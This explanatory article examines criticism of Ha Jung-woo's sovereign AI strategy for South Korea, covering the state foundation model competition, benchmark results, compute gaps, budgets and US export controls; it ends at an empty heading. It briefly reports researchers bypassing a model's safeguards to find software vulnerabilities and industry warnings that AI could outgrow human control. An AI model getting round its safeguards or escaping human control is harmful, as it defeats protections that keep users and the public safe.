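# Criticism of Ha Jung-woo's sovereign AI strategy and his replies

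## Ha Jung-woo, his idea of sovereign AI and the programs behind it

Ha Jung-woo (born 1977) is a South Korean computer scientist who led artificial intelligence research at the internet company Naver before entering government in 2025. He is the country's most prominent advocate of sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to develop and run AI under its own control. Koreans disagree about how much of that AI has to be built domestically, and much of the criticism of Ha stems from this disagreement. Critics argue that Korean models cannot keep up with the best American and Chinese ones, that building them wastes money, and that Ha had ties to companies the state supported. Several of these complaints concern programs the science ministry runs, so Ha's part in them depends on which office he held at the time and what he could decide there.

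Ha earned all three of his degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. He joined Naver in 2015, led its Clova AI Research group from 2017 and took over its AI Lab in October 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. He later headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud. The Korea Times (2025) credits him with leading the development of Naver's Korean large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to write and answer questions.

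On June 15, 2025, President Lee Jae-myung made Ha senior presidential secretary for AI, a post Lee had just created. Lee accepted his resignation on April 28, 2026, as Digital Today reported. Ha then ran for the ruling Democratic Party in a Busan by-election on June 3 and lost by 1,382 votes, according to The Korea Times' *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory*. On August 30 the presidential office brought him back, with the rank of minister, as standing vice chairman of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the AI strategy council), which the president chairs.

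### From Korean-language models to power and chips

At Naver, Ha argued for sovereign AI mainly from language and culture. Yoo (2024), in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, quotes him calling AI "basically a projection of certain values". Ha reasoned that a model takes its values from its training data, and that the leading models project the values of American users because they learn mostly from data produced in the United States. In his view, a society that wants AI to fit its own norms therefore needs models trained on its own data. One of his examples was that early American models called the East Sea the "Sea of Japan", a sensitive issue in Korea.

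Naver had a product that fitted the argument. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) presents a family of models tailored to Korean language and culture, and offers it as guidance for other countries that want "sovereign LLMs". The company was already selling the approach abroad, including in Saudi Arabia. *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024), published under Naver's AI brand, CLOVA, defines a country's AI as sovereign if the models it uses reflect its norms and can sustain growth, even if they were not built with local technology. That is a company text, and Ha's present position on local technology is stricter.

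Ha's case had always been about more than language. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025), written a month after he entered government, describes it as already covering the "full stack", the chain of components from memory chips and cloud services to data and skilled people. Ha also held that a country should not entrust critical systems for diplomacy or defense to foreign firms. In a December 2025 interview with The Asia Business Daily (*Ha Jungwoo, Chief AI Officer, Interview with Asia Business Daily*), he said that no other country has the same balance of energy, chips, data centers, language models and industrial robots as South Korea.

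Ha stated the wider idea most clearly on September 2, 2026, at a National Assembly forum, in his first outside lecture as vice chairman. 최 (2026), in *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*, reports him saying that sovereign AI covers everything from electric power to the use of AI, not only a model that knows Korean and understands Korean culture. He defined AI sovereignty as developing the capabilities Korea can build up strategically and being able to fill the gaps with global partners on its own initiative, since Korea cannot do everything itself.

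Most of the lecture was about infrastructure. Ha described data centers as "token factories", after the small units in which AI systems process and produce text, images or code. He wants Korea to sell that output abroad, including instructions that move robots in foreign shipyards and car plants. He argued that building data centers and renting them to foreign technology companies would leave too little value in the country. He therefore said operators should have to install Korean AI chips and contribute to local industry in return for power, land and tax breaks. He also asked for heavy investment in undersea cables, since Korea has few direct routes across the Pacific.

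Ha's main reason for wanting sovereignty has also changed. The cultural argument assumes that a foreign model will misrepresent Korea. At his first press conference as vice chairman, on August 31, Ha spoke instead about foreign models becoming unavailable. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) reports his warning that controls on the most capable models could return at any time, with the American control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June as his example. Even a foreign model with a flawless grasp of Korean history could become unavailable, so critics who point out that foreign systems now speak good Korean are addressing only his older argument.

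Ha's idea of sovereign AI does not mean self-sufficiency. As secretary, he defended buying Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which developers train most large models) while the state helped Korean firms develop alternatives. Days before his 2025 appointment, he wrote that Korea could not become an AI power "by domestic efforts alone" and should lead a coalition of middle powers. But he firmly believes Korea should build its own frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models in the world at a given time. *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"* (최 and 안, 2026) records a question-and-answer session in which he conceded that Korea would not need to develop frontier AI if foreign open models were enough. He thinks they are not, because unequal access to the best AI would create a gap in almost every industry.

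Ha agrees that no country can build everything alone, so that complaint doesn't count against his position. The complaint that frontier models are the wrong thing for Korea to build does challenge it, because his definition of sovereign AI gives no test for deciding which capabilities are strategic. A critic can accept the whole definition and still argue that Korea should get its models from partners.

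### The national foundation model project

The main program for building Korean models is the national foundation model project, a competition run by the Ministry of Science and ICT. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government announced the project in January 2025, under an acting president and before Ha took office. Officials designed it during the first half of that year under the working title "World Best LLM". The original goal was to reach about 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models.

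On August 4, 2025, the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, the startup Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI (part of the games group NCSoft) and LG AI Research. It turned down teams led by Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and the university KAIST. According to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the ministry judged technical ability, goals, strategy and expected impact. It gave credit for building models "from scratch" and for letting other companies use the results commercially.

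The teams receive help in kind more than cash:

- **Data.** The ministry set aside 10 billion won for data bought jointly and 20 billion won for broadcast video. Each team also got 2.8 billion won to build datasets of its own.
- **Chips.** Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research were to get either 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs or 1,024 of the older H100s in 2025. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none that year because the ministry had picked them to lease GPUs to the project. They were to become eligible in the second half of 2026.
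- **People.** Only Upstage asked for this support, which pays the salaries and research costs of teams recruited from abroad.

The plan was to evaluate the teams every six months and drop one each time, until two remained in 2027. But in January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams at once, Naver Cloud's and NC AI's. It then held an extra selection to fill a vacant place, and Motif, which had lost in 2025, won it.

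The second evaluation, announced on August 18, 2026, eliminated Motif again and left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. According to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026), benchmarks (standard tests of model performance) counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. The gaps between the best and worst teams in these categories were 4, 2.4 and 5 points, respectively, and a different team led each category. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had outstanding technology but scored somewhat lower on usability. Because the gaps were so small, a different weighting might have eliminated a different team, which is one reason the scoring was disputed.

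The remaining teams get more computing power, with about 1,000 B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026, up from roughly 768 in the first half. A ministry official valued the support at about 40 billion won a team, or 120 billion won in total, based on the cost of renting the chips for six months. These figures come from the ministry's briefing, as reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

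A third evaluation will reduce the three teams to two. In August the decision was due by the end of the year, according to Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). By October the ministry expected it in February 2027, a month before the planned start of its separate and much larger frontier AI program. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports doubts about whether the two winners will get the support originally promised, and says the government is considering incentives for finalists that join the new program.

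### Who decides what

Three bodies share responsibility for Korean AI policy, and Ha has worked in two of them. The science ministry runs the programs. It picks the teams, decides how they are scored and supplies the chips. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who heads the ministry, used to lead LG AI Research, one of the three remaining competitors.

The presidential secretary for AI plans the national agenda, then coordinates and supports the ministries as they carry it out. Ha describes the office as purely a staff organization. Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee and lawmaker, now holds the job.

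The AI strategy council, which brings together ministers and private experts, started work on September 8, 2025. Its main product so far is an action plan of 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, which Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026) dates to February 2026. Ha describes the council as carrying out policy, above all on large projects that no single ministry can manage. The two means of influence he named on August 31 are less direct than carrying out policy. The government now counts AI results when it evaluates each ministry, and the council reviews AI spending and gives its opinion, but the Ministry of Planning and Budget still draws up the budget.

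Ha has complained about arrangements like this. In *AI War 2.0*, a book he wrote with Han Sang-gi while still at Naver, he argued that Korea's biggest problem in governing AI was that no leader or organization had authority over planning, execution and budget together. He proposed a ministry for AI and digital innovation. Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book* quotes him as writing that presidential secretaries "are only assistants". By that standard, neither of his two posts has given him the powers he thought necessary. This makes it harder to blame him for a particular ministry decision, and it limits what he can promise critics.

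The formal division does not show how much informal influence Ha had. According to Digital Today, the secretary designs overall AI strategy and the ministry implements it. Ha also led the new government's early policy work. 장 (2026), in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, notes that the three bodies could review the same projects if their boundaries stay unclear.

The dates are easier to establish:

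| Date | Decision | Ha's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Government announces the national foundation model project | Naver executive |
| August 2025 | Ministry selects the five teams | Presidential secretary |
| January 2026 | Ministry drops Naver Cloud and NC AI | Presidential secretary |
| February 2026 | Government confirms the AI action plan | Presidential secretary |
| August 18, 2026 | Ministry drops Motif and increases chip support | None |
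| October 2026 | Ministry confirms the third evaluation and plans for the frontier AI program | Vice chairman of the council |

Ha held no public office from the end of April to the end of August 2026. His predecessor as vice chairman, Lim Moon-young, had also left to run for parliament, so both senior AI posts outside the ministry were empty. Bae ran the council as co-vice chairman in the meantime, as Ha acknowledged (최 and 안, 2026, *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*). Motif's removal and the ministry's August announcement that it was reviewing support for frontier-level models both came during this period. When reporters asked Ha on August 31 whether a separate frontier program would follow, he said that the ministry was in charge and that discussion would start from its plan.

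On September 8 Ha said that both evaluations could have been better, and that experts from the ministry and the council would work together to improve the methods, the criteria and the way the project runs, according to 안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*. The ministry is responsible for how it scored Motif, but Ha would share responsibility for a third evaluation with the same faults. The council is also consulting on the current budget, so he has some say in AI spending but not the final decision. Whatever office he holds, Ha believes that Korea must be able to build frontier models, and criticism of that belief applies to him directly.

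## Whether Korean models can keep up with the leading laboratories

The claim that Korean models cannot keep up is an argument about speed and scale. No single critic makes the whole of it, and the officials who run the national foundation model project accept parts of it themselves. It has three steps:

1. The frontier moves fast, so a model that matches the best today will be well behind them in a year.
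2. Staying close takes computing power on a scale that Korea has not committed.
3. A Korean model built to a fixed target will therefore be behind by the time its developers finish it.

Choi Kyoung-jin, who heads a research center on AI and data policy at Gachon University, recalled in an October article by Lee for The Korea Times that the project's original purpose was to build what then counted as a frontier model. But "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," he said. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon raised a similar concern on August 27, when he asked whether evaluation and competition methods that were a year and a half old still suited a field that changes every three to six months (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

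The most important statement on computing power came from Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung. Announcing the results of the second evaluation on August 18, he said that the current scale of support and form of competition made it hard to catch the top models, and that the ministry would review both. Most of that support is chips. In a column five days later, Ahn Kwang-sub, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, agreed with Ryu and praised his candor, but warned against a review limited to how much more support to give.

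Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, came closest to saying that Korea should stop trying. He told The Korea Times that the project's goal was getting harder to reach as the leading models advanced, but he recommended concentrating resources on frontier AI. Choi wanted the government to state its goal and how long it expects to need. Neither man concluded that Korea should give up, and neither was criticizing Ha.

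The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the target is fixed, since the original target, about 95 percent of the leaders' performance, rises whenever the leaders improve. The tests, however, fell behind. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, said that developers worldwide had turned to agents, difficult reasoning and coding while the second evaluation was still under way. For the third, the ministry wants a "moving target" that it will work out with the teams. That should keep the tests current, but it does not bring Korean models any closer to the leaders, and the teams have an obvious interest in a target they can reach.

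The ministry has also changed its goal. At a parliamentary audit on October 6, Bae said the third stage should produce models close to the level of the open-weight models in use around the world, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"⋯해킹 사태에는 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"*. Anyone can download, run and adapt the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Most of the strongest American models are closed, so the new goal sounds like a retreat from the 95 percent target, though how large a retreat depends on which open-weight models Bae has in mind.

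### What the scores show

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, to measure the four models in the second evaluation. Its Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score out of 100. The August version used nine tests, covering office work, banking tasks, coding, scientific reasoning, factual knowledge and long documents. The index scores below come from 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*, and the ministry's totals come from 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*.

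| Team and model | Intelligence Index, August 13, 2026 | Ministry's total score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |

Motif led the index by ten points but finished last overall. The government said that Motif 3 had scored higher on the index than any other model from outside the United States and China. Motif's result is therefore the best evidence that a Korean team can compete, although the team is no longer in the project.

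The teams' scores in the ministry's detailed results also depended heavily on the choice of test. The four teams averaged 9.48 out of 25 points (38 percent) on the Artificial Analysis part of the evaluation, but 13.05 out of 15 (87 percent) on tests by the National Information Society Agency, a Korean public body. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the agency's tests covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions.

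In *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (이, 2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University makes a serious case against relying on the international index. He points out that it consists mainly of English text, does not directly test Korean legal and administrative language, and gives little information about whether a service stays fast, stable and affordable with many users at once. He adds that companies start training for a score once investors and officials care about it. These are good reasons not to choose a model for Korean government offices by its index score alone, but they are weaker as a reply to the claim that Korean models trail, and he agrees that global benchmarks are needed to measure that gap. Ahn, an academic consulted for *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), also wants a wider range of tests, but expects a good model to do well on any of them.

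Comparing the Korean models with the best ones of late 2026 is harder, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the index. In version 4.3, it added tests of coding and office automation and gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train for. It has since rebuilt the index as version 5, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, gives Upstage's model 24.7 on its page *Solar Open2 250B*, apparently using one of the later versions. The model scored 37 in August, so most of the drop probably reflects harder tests.

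Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best closed models, scored 65 at its maximum setting on Artificial Analysis' page for the model in November 2026. Solar Open2's 24.7 is 38 percent of that, but the comparison is rough because the two scores may come from different versions of the index. If the original target had meant index points, a Korean model would have needed about 62. For SK Telecom and LG, the August scores are a better guide than any from the newer versions. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* gives an estimated score of 14 on version 4.3.2, but that score is for the model LG released in December 2025, not K-EXAONE 2.0.

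The best open-weight models are close to the closed ones on at least one test, which Artificial Analysis runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 1672, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1676 at its high setting, which is below its maximum setting. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the two are level. If Bae meant models like Kimi, his new aim is not much easier than the old one, but it is much easier if he meant the open-weight models that companies already run on their own servers.

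Korean models are also improving quickly. Upstage's Solar Pro 4, a commercial model separate from its entry in the project, scored 1277 on a test of realistic office work, up from 498 for its predecessor. The human baseline is 1000, and Qwen3.7 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored just below Solar Pro 4. However, Solar Pro 4's factual knowledge hardly changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy stayed at about 19 percent, and that it made far fewer false statements mainly because it declined to answer more often. SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 beat its predecessor by an average of 32.2 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. These gains don't show whether the gap is closing, because the leading models were improving over the same months.

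### The gap in computing power

LG AI Research co-president Lim Woo-hyung said in August that LG had to make its model much larger to compete with frontier models, and that small models alone would not close the gap. He described the modest gains so far as a stage the company had to go through, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. Larger models generally take more chips to train, and the state's support looks smallest in its provision of chips.

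Each team now gets about 1,000 GPUs, and Bae told parliament on October 23 that the planned frontier AI program would provide 10,000 or more (서 (2026), *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Converting these numbers into electric power allows a comparison with the largest American sites. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B200, a server with eight B200 GPUs, lists a maximum power draw of about 14.3 kilowatts. That is roughly 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server's other parts.

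- **Now:** 1,000 GPUs × 1.8 kilowatts = 1.8 megawatts per team.
- **Planned:** 10,000 GPUs × 1.8 kilowatts = 18 megawatts.
- **Largest operating AI data center:** Colossus 2 in the United States, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026).

Colossus 2 has more than 500 times the power that one Korean team's chips would draw. After the planned tenfold increase, it would still have more than 50 times as much. The calculation assumes B200s throughout, and newer chips could do more work per watt. The American sites may also have grown by the time the frontier program starts.

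The ratio overstates the gap in other ways. A data center of that size might not use all its power to train one model, since companies also use their chips to run experiments and answer users. The Korean figure leaves out any chips the companies own or rent themselves. Computing power is also not the only factor. Motif joined the project last and still scored 16 points more than LG on the index. Following the leading laboratories takes fewer resources than leading, because developers can learn from published methods and open-weight models without repeating all the experiments behind them.

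Better design can also reduce the hardware a model needs. Upstage says Solar Open2 runs on two GPUs, while some recent models need 16 B200s (안, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"*). That is an advantage for a company that wants to run the model on its own machines, but the ministry is worried about a shortage of chips for building the next model, not for running a finished one.

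A team with 1,800 kilowatts can build a good model, perhaps a very good one for its size, but it would probably struggle to stay near the frontier year after year if its rivals can use the same published methods with far more chips. The claim about computing power holds up for the current project. It is less certain for the frontier program, which would have a single team and 10,000 newer chips.

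### Ha's replies

Ha does not dispute that Korea is behind. On August 31 he said that Korea must maintain its own ability to make frontier models, through the current project or another one, according to The Korea Times. On this view, a Korean model is worth building even if it trails the leading ones, because the work lets the country keep the people and experience it would need if foreign models became unavailable.

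That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks second place is worthless, because a model well below the frontier can still summarize documents, answer the public's questions and write ordinary software. It is less convincing when applied to officials' reasons for going further. Bae justified the frontier program partly by the need to respond to cybersecurity threats, and a defender with a much weaker model than the attacker's may not be safe. Ha's argument depends on how far behind Korea can fall before the capacity stops being useful, and he did not give a limit on August 31.

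The AI strategy council held a seminar in Seoul on October 1 on slowing AI development, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies warned in September that AI could outgrow human control. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, argued that a slowdown in Korea alone would lock in the gap with the big foreign companies. He wanted Korea to acquire AI that can improve itself first and consider slowing down afterwards. Upstage is one of the three companies still competing for state support, so he has an interest in whether Korea slows down.

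Two safety specialists had other priorities. Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University said that existing regulatory categories were inadequate for managing systems with such broad and hard-to-predict abilities. Lee Han-ul of the AI security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to evaluate and control AI models independently, while working with other countries. Ha called safe frontier capability a necessity, both for Korea's place in the global AI supply chain and for its goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*).

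Kim is right that Korea would fall further behind if it alone slowed down, but that does not mean Korea can catch up by carrying on. An international slowdown would help Korea by giving it more time to close the gap. Lee Han-ul's proposal may not require a Korean frontier model, since evaluators can test models that others have built.

Ha's other answer is to change the project. On August 31 he called for a review of whether it was keeping to its purpose, whether it remained viable and how it could narrow the gap. On October 6 an engineer asked him how Korean models could stay competitive while foreign ones updated so quickly. Ha replied that Korean models had improved since last year but still had to close the gap with the United States and China. He suggested also judging models by how often developers around the world choose them for agents and services. He stressed that these were personal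 proposals, not government policy, according to *하정우 부위원장 "독파모, 시험 점수 넘어 실제 선택받는 모델 돼야"* (김, 2026).

Counting actual use would solve part of the problem. Developers switch when a better model appears, so the standard would rise as the leading models improved, and a company could not meet it by training for a known set of questions. But it is a harsh standard for a model that trails the leaders. The early evidence for Upstage is mixed. Ahn found in August that the Korean web portal Daum was the second-largest user of Solar Pro 4 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, with 16.7 billion tokens. That is real demand, but Upstage had already arranged to put its models on Daum and was selling at a 90 percent discount, so the figure does little to show whether developers abroad would choose a Korean model at full price.

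Ha also wants the teams to offer smaller models and better tools for connecting them to other software. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them on the outputs of a larger one, so he argues that Korea needs a strong large model even if most companies will use small ones. This is a better reason than prestige for building large models, but it does not establish that the large model has to be Korean.

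Ha's most optimistic reply was a Facebook post on October 20, which *하정우 "韓 AI 선도국 진입, 독자 모델·인프라 투자 결실…이제 진짜 승부"* (장, 2026) reported the next day. The American firm Boston Consulting Group had just moved South Korea and Japan into the top group of its *AI Maturity Matrix 2026*, alongside the United States, China, Britain, Canada and Singapore. Ha said this showed that the foundation model project and the spending on GPUs were winning international recognition and starting to produce results, and added that the real contest was only beginning.

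BCG compared more than 75 economies on how strongly AI could affect their industries and jobs and on how ready they were to benefit, not on how well their models performed. Readiness covered national goals, skills, policy, investment, research and the wider AI ecosystem, and this year BCG added indicators for computing power, regulation and the development of a country's own models. It praised Korea for its ability to develop models and for its large public investment. The ranking is good evidence that Korea has built up more AI capacity than most countries. Using it to show that the investment has paid off is partly circular, because BCG counted the investment itself in Korea's favor. Canada and Singapore are in the same group, and neither has a company whose models match those of the American leaders.

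## Whether Korea should pay to build what it could buy or download

Critics who say Korea wastes money on AI make two arguments. Some say a Korean model duplicates what the country could get for very little, because foreign models already do the work and some of the best are free open-weight models. Others accept that Korea should build models but object to paying twice, once for the national foundation model project and again for the frontier AI program.

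Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the Reform Party, would rather spend the money on applications. At a Korea Times roundtable on October 28, he said the government should build national ontologies instead of handing out free chatbots. An ontology here is a structured map of data and the relationships within it that AI systems can use. He complained that ministries had received AI budgets without any such plan, so officials could think only of buying more GPUs. His own office had turned records of 1.05 million products and 2.8 million orders from the Public Procurement Service into ontologies. *Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end with developing models* (Nam, 2026) reports that the analysis found signs of possible misuse of 562.8 billion won. In one case, public institutions paid 200,000 won each for power strips that normally cost 60,000.

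That is a good example of AI being useful without a new national model, since an ontology can work with whichever model is best. However, signs of misuse are not yet savings, and the government is also paying for applications. The science ministry's 2027 budget proposal had 1.86 trillion won for AI services and their use. It had 5.59 trillion won for top-level models and related technology, about seven times the 796 billion won for data centers, robotics and chips combined, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Anyone who thinks Korea should back its chipmakers first could cite that ratio, although it excludes other ministries' spending.

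Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University objects to paying for both the national foundation model and a frontier-level Korean model. He expects companies and public institutions to use the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the national foundation model with few users. He therefore doubts that the government needs to continue the older project just to comply with its own policy, as Lee reported. But if users pick the better model, they will also choose an American or Chinese model over the Korean frontier model he prefers, unless the Korean one is the best. If it isn't, defenders of the frontier program need some reason other than winning users.

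Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University advised the government to consider upgrading existing models and to avoid duplicate spending on datasets and other resources. The ministry wants 800 billion won for frontier training data, after setting aside about 44 billion won for data when the foundation model project began. The state can avoid paying twice for the same dataset if it secures the rights for both programs. Sharing chips is harder, since two teams can't use the same GPU at full capacity at the same time.

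Ending the older project would save little. At the ministry's rate for late 2026, supporting two finalists for another six months would cost about 80 billion won, less than 2 percent of the money planned for the frontier program. Ending the project would also break a promise to companies that competed for the support.

### The frontier AI program

The ministry plans to put about 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) into the program through an independent fund, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). That is half of its proposed AI budget for 2027. Three items in the proposal add up to roughly this sum:

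- **Chips:** 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin.
- **Data:** 800 billion won for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data.
- **People:** 25 billion won for training specialists in generative AI.

The National Assembly passed the national budget on December 2. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, according to 조 (2026), *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. The program's final sum may therefore differ from the ministry's request.

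Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung traced the frontier program to April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June and concluded that the foundation model project was too small to be an adequate response. Ryu gave this account at a briefing on October 2. According to ZDNet Korea, the briefing left reporters unsure what would happen to the older project, so the ministry clarified that night that it would run to its planned end and that the frontier program would be separate but linked to it.

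The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the two winners of the third evaluation. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that handing those companies about ten times as many chips as before would have exposed the ministry to charges of favoritism. The ministry decided instead to hold a new open call and take equity in return for its money. Unlike a grant, which leaves the whole benefit with the company, equity lets the state recover its money if the company does well. But it also makes the state part-owner of a company whose products its own agencies may buy.

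Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the People Power Party, questioned Bae about the program at two parliamentary audits. On October 6 he asked who had decided on it, where and how, and demanded the records. Bae answered that he had proposed it himself and had discussed it with the budget authorities and the presidential office. He said officials had not yet written up some of the minutes because the program was still at the idea stage (서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*).

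On October 23 Park put the total at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that a company with so much capital could amount to monopolistic favoritism toward a particular group, and that businesses might feel pressured to invest. He also asked why the ministry would not release the draft budget it had reportedly sent to the budget authorities on May 29. Bae replied that the president had not ordered the program and that the ministry had handed over every official record. He said Park's office could inspect the draft, but the budget authorities opposed releasing it. He added that the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

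By Bae's account, the program was his idea. Park's questions were about the ministry, not Ha. Ha held no office on May 29, although the ministry had begun its review in April, during his last weeks as presidential secretary.

Bae's answers are less clear about whom the program will favor. An open call lets more companies apply, but the winner would still receive far more than any team has had so far. Ryu promised a fair chance to startups and to companies outside the foundation model project. He also said that the ministry would link its choice to the results of the third evaluation, which only the three remaining teams will have. Private investors face uncertainty too. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still could not tell what they would gain by taking part.

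### Ha's insurance argument

Ha's main reply to the charge of duplication is that Korea needs insurance. As he put it to reporters on August 31 (최 and 안), the argument runs as follows:

1. Models such as Mythos have become powerful tools for hacking, so export controls on the strongest models will become more likely.
2. A gap in access to AI turns into a gap in almost every industry.
3. Korea must therefore be able to build a competitive model itself, in case it loses access to the best foreign ones.

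In a speech on July 18, between his two government posts, Ha compared the trend to how states once managed nuclear weapons. According to Financial News, he said a country needs at least one excellent AI of its own to cope with such controls. If he is right, a Korean model could be worth paying for even if few people would choose it while the American ones are available, which would answer the objection that users will pick the better model.

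His evidence is the American export control of June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models were unaffected.

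The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 trusted companies and institutions, according to *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 수출 통제 2주 만에 부분 완화* (문, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

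Four Korean members of Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5: Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Financial News reported at the time that they had joined about ten days earlier and had barely begun to use the model. 김 wrote on July 1 that they would regain access, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company had so far restored Mythos 5 only to US organizations and was still working with the US government on access for partners abroad. The interruption probably lasted longer than 18 days for the four Korean members.

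The episode strongly supports Ha's first step. The order took effect immediately, made no exception for allies and rested on a finding whose importance Anthropic disputed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the case was not isolated. The episode is much weaker evidence for the second step. Korean companies lost two models that had been out for three days and kept all the older ones, so the damage was probably small. Ha's argument for the second step needs a cutoff that lasts longer and covers more models.

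### Whether open-weight models are insurance enough

An export control can stop a company from serving a model to Koreans, but it can't delete weights they have already downloaded. If Korea had good open-weight models on its own servers, it would lose only the difference between those and the best closed models. On one of Artificial Analysis's tests, that difference was close to zero in late 2026. Anthropic's account of the June order is also evidence that the difference is small. The company tested other models and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report.

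This protection weakens over time. Korean engineers can adapt a downloaded model, but closed models keep improving, and Korea can keep pace only if foreign developers keep publishing new weights. Relying on Kimi would replace dependence on decisions in Washington with dependence on decisions in China. Security agencies may also refuse to put a Chinese model into critical systems, however well it scores.

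Downloaded models therefore weaken Ha's argument most if Korea loses access to closed models briefly, since last month's model is nearly as good as this month's, and least if the cutoff lasts for years and new open models also become unavailable. Either way Korea would need chips, which account for about four-fifths of the planned 4.7 trillion won. The same GPUs could run downloaded models if the attempt to build a Korean one failed.

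### When the insurance would pay

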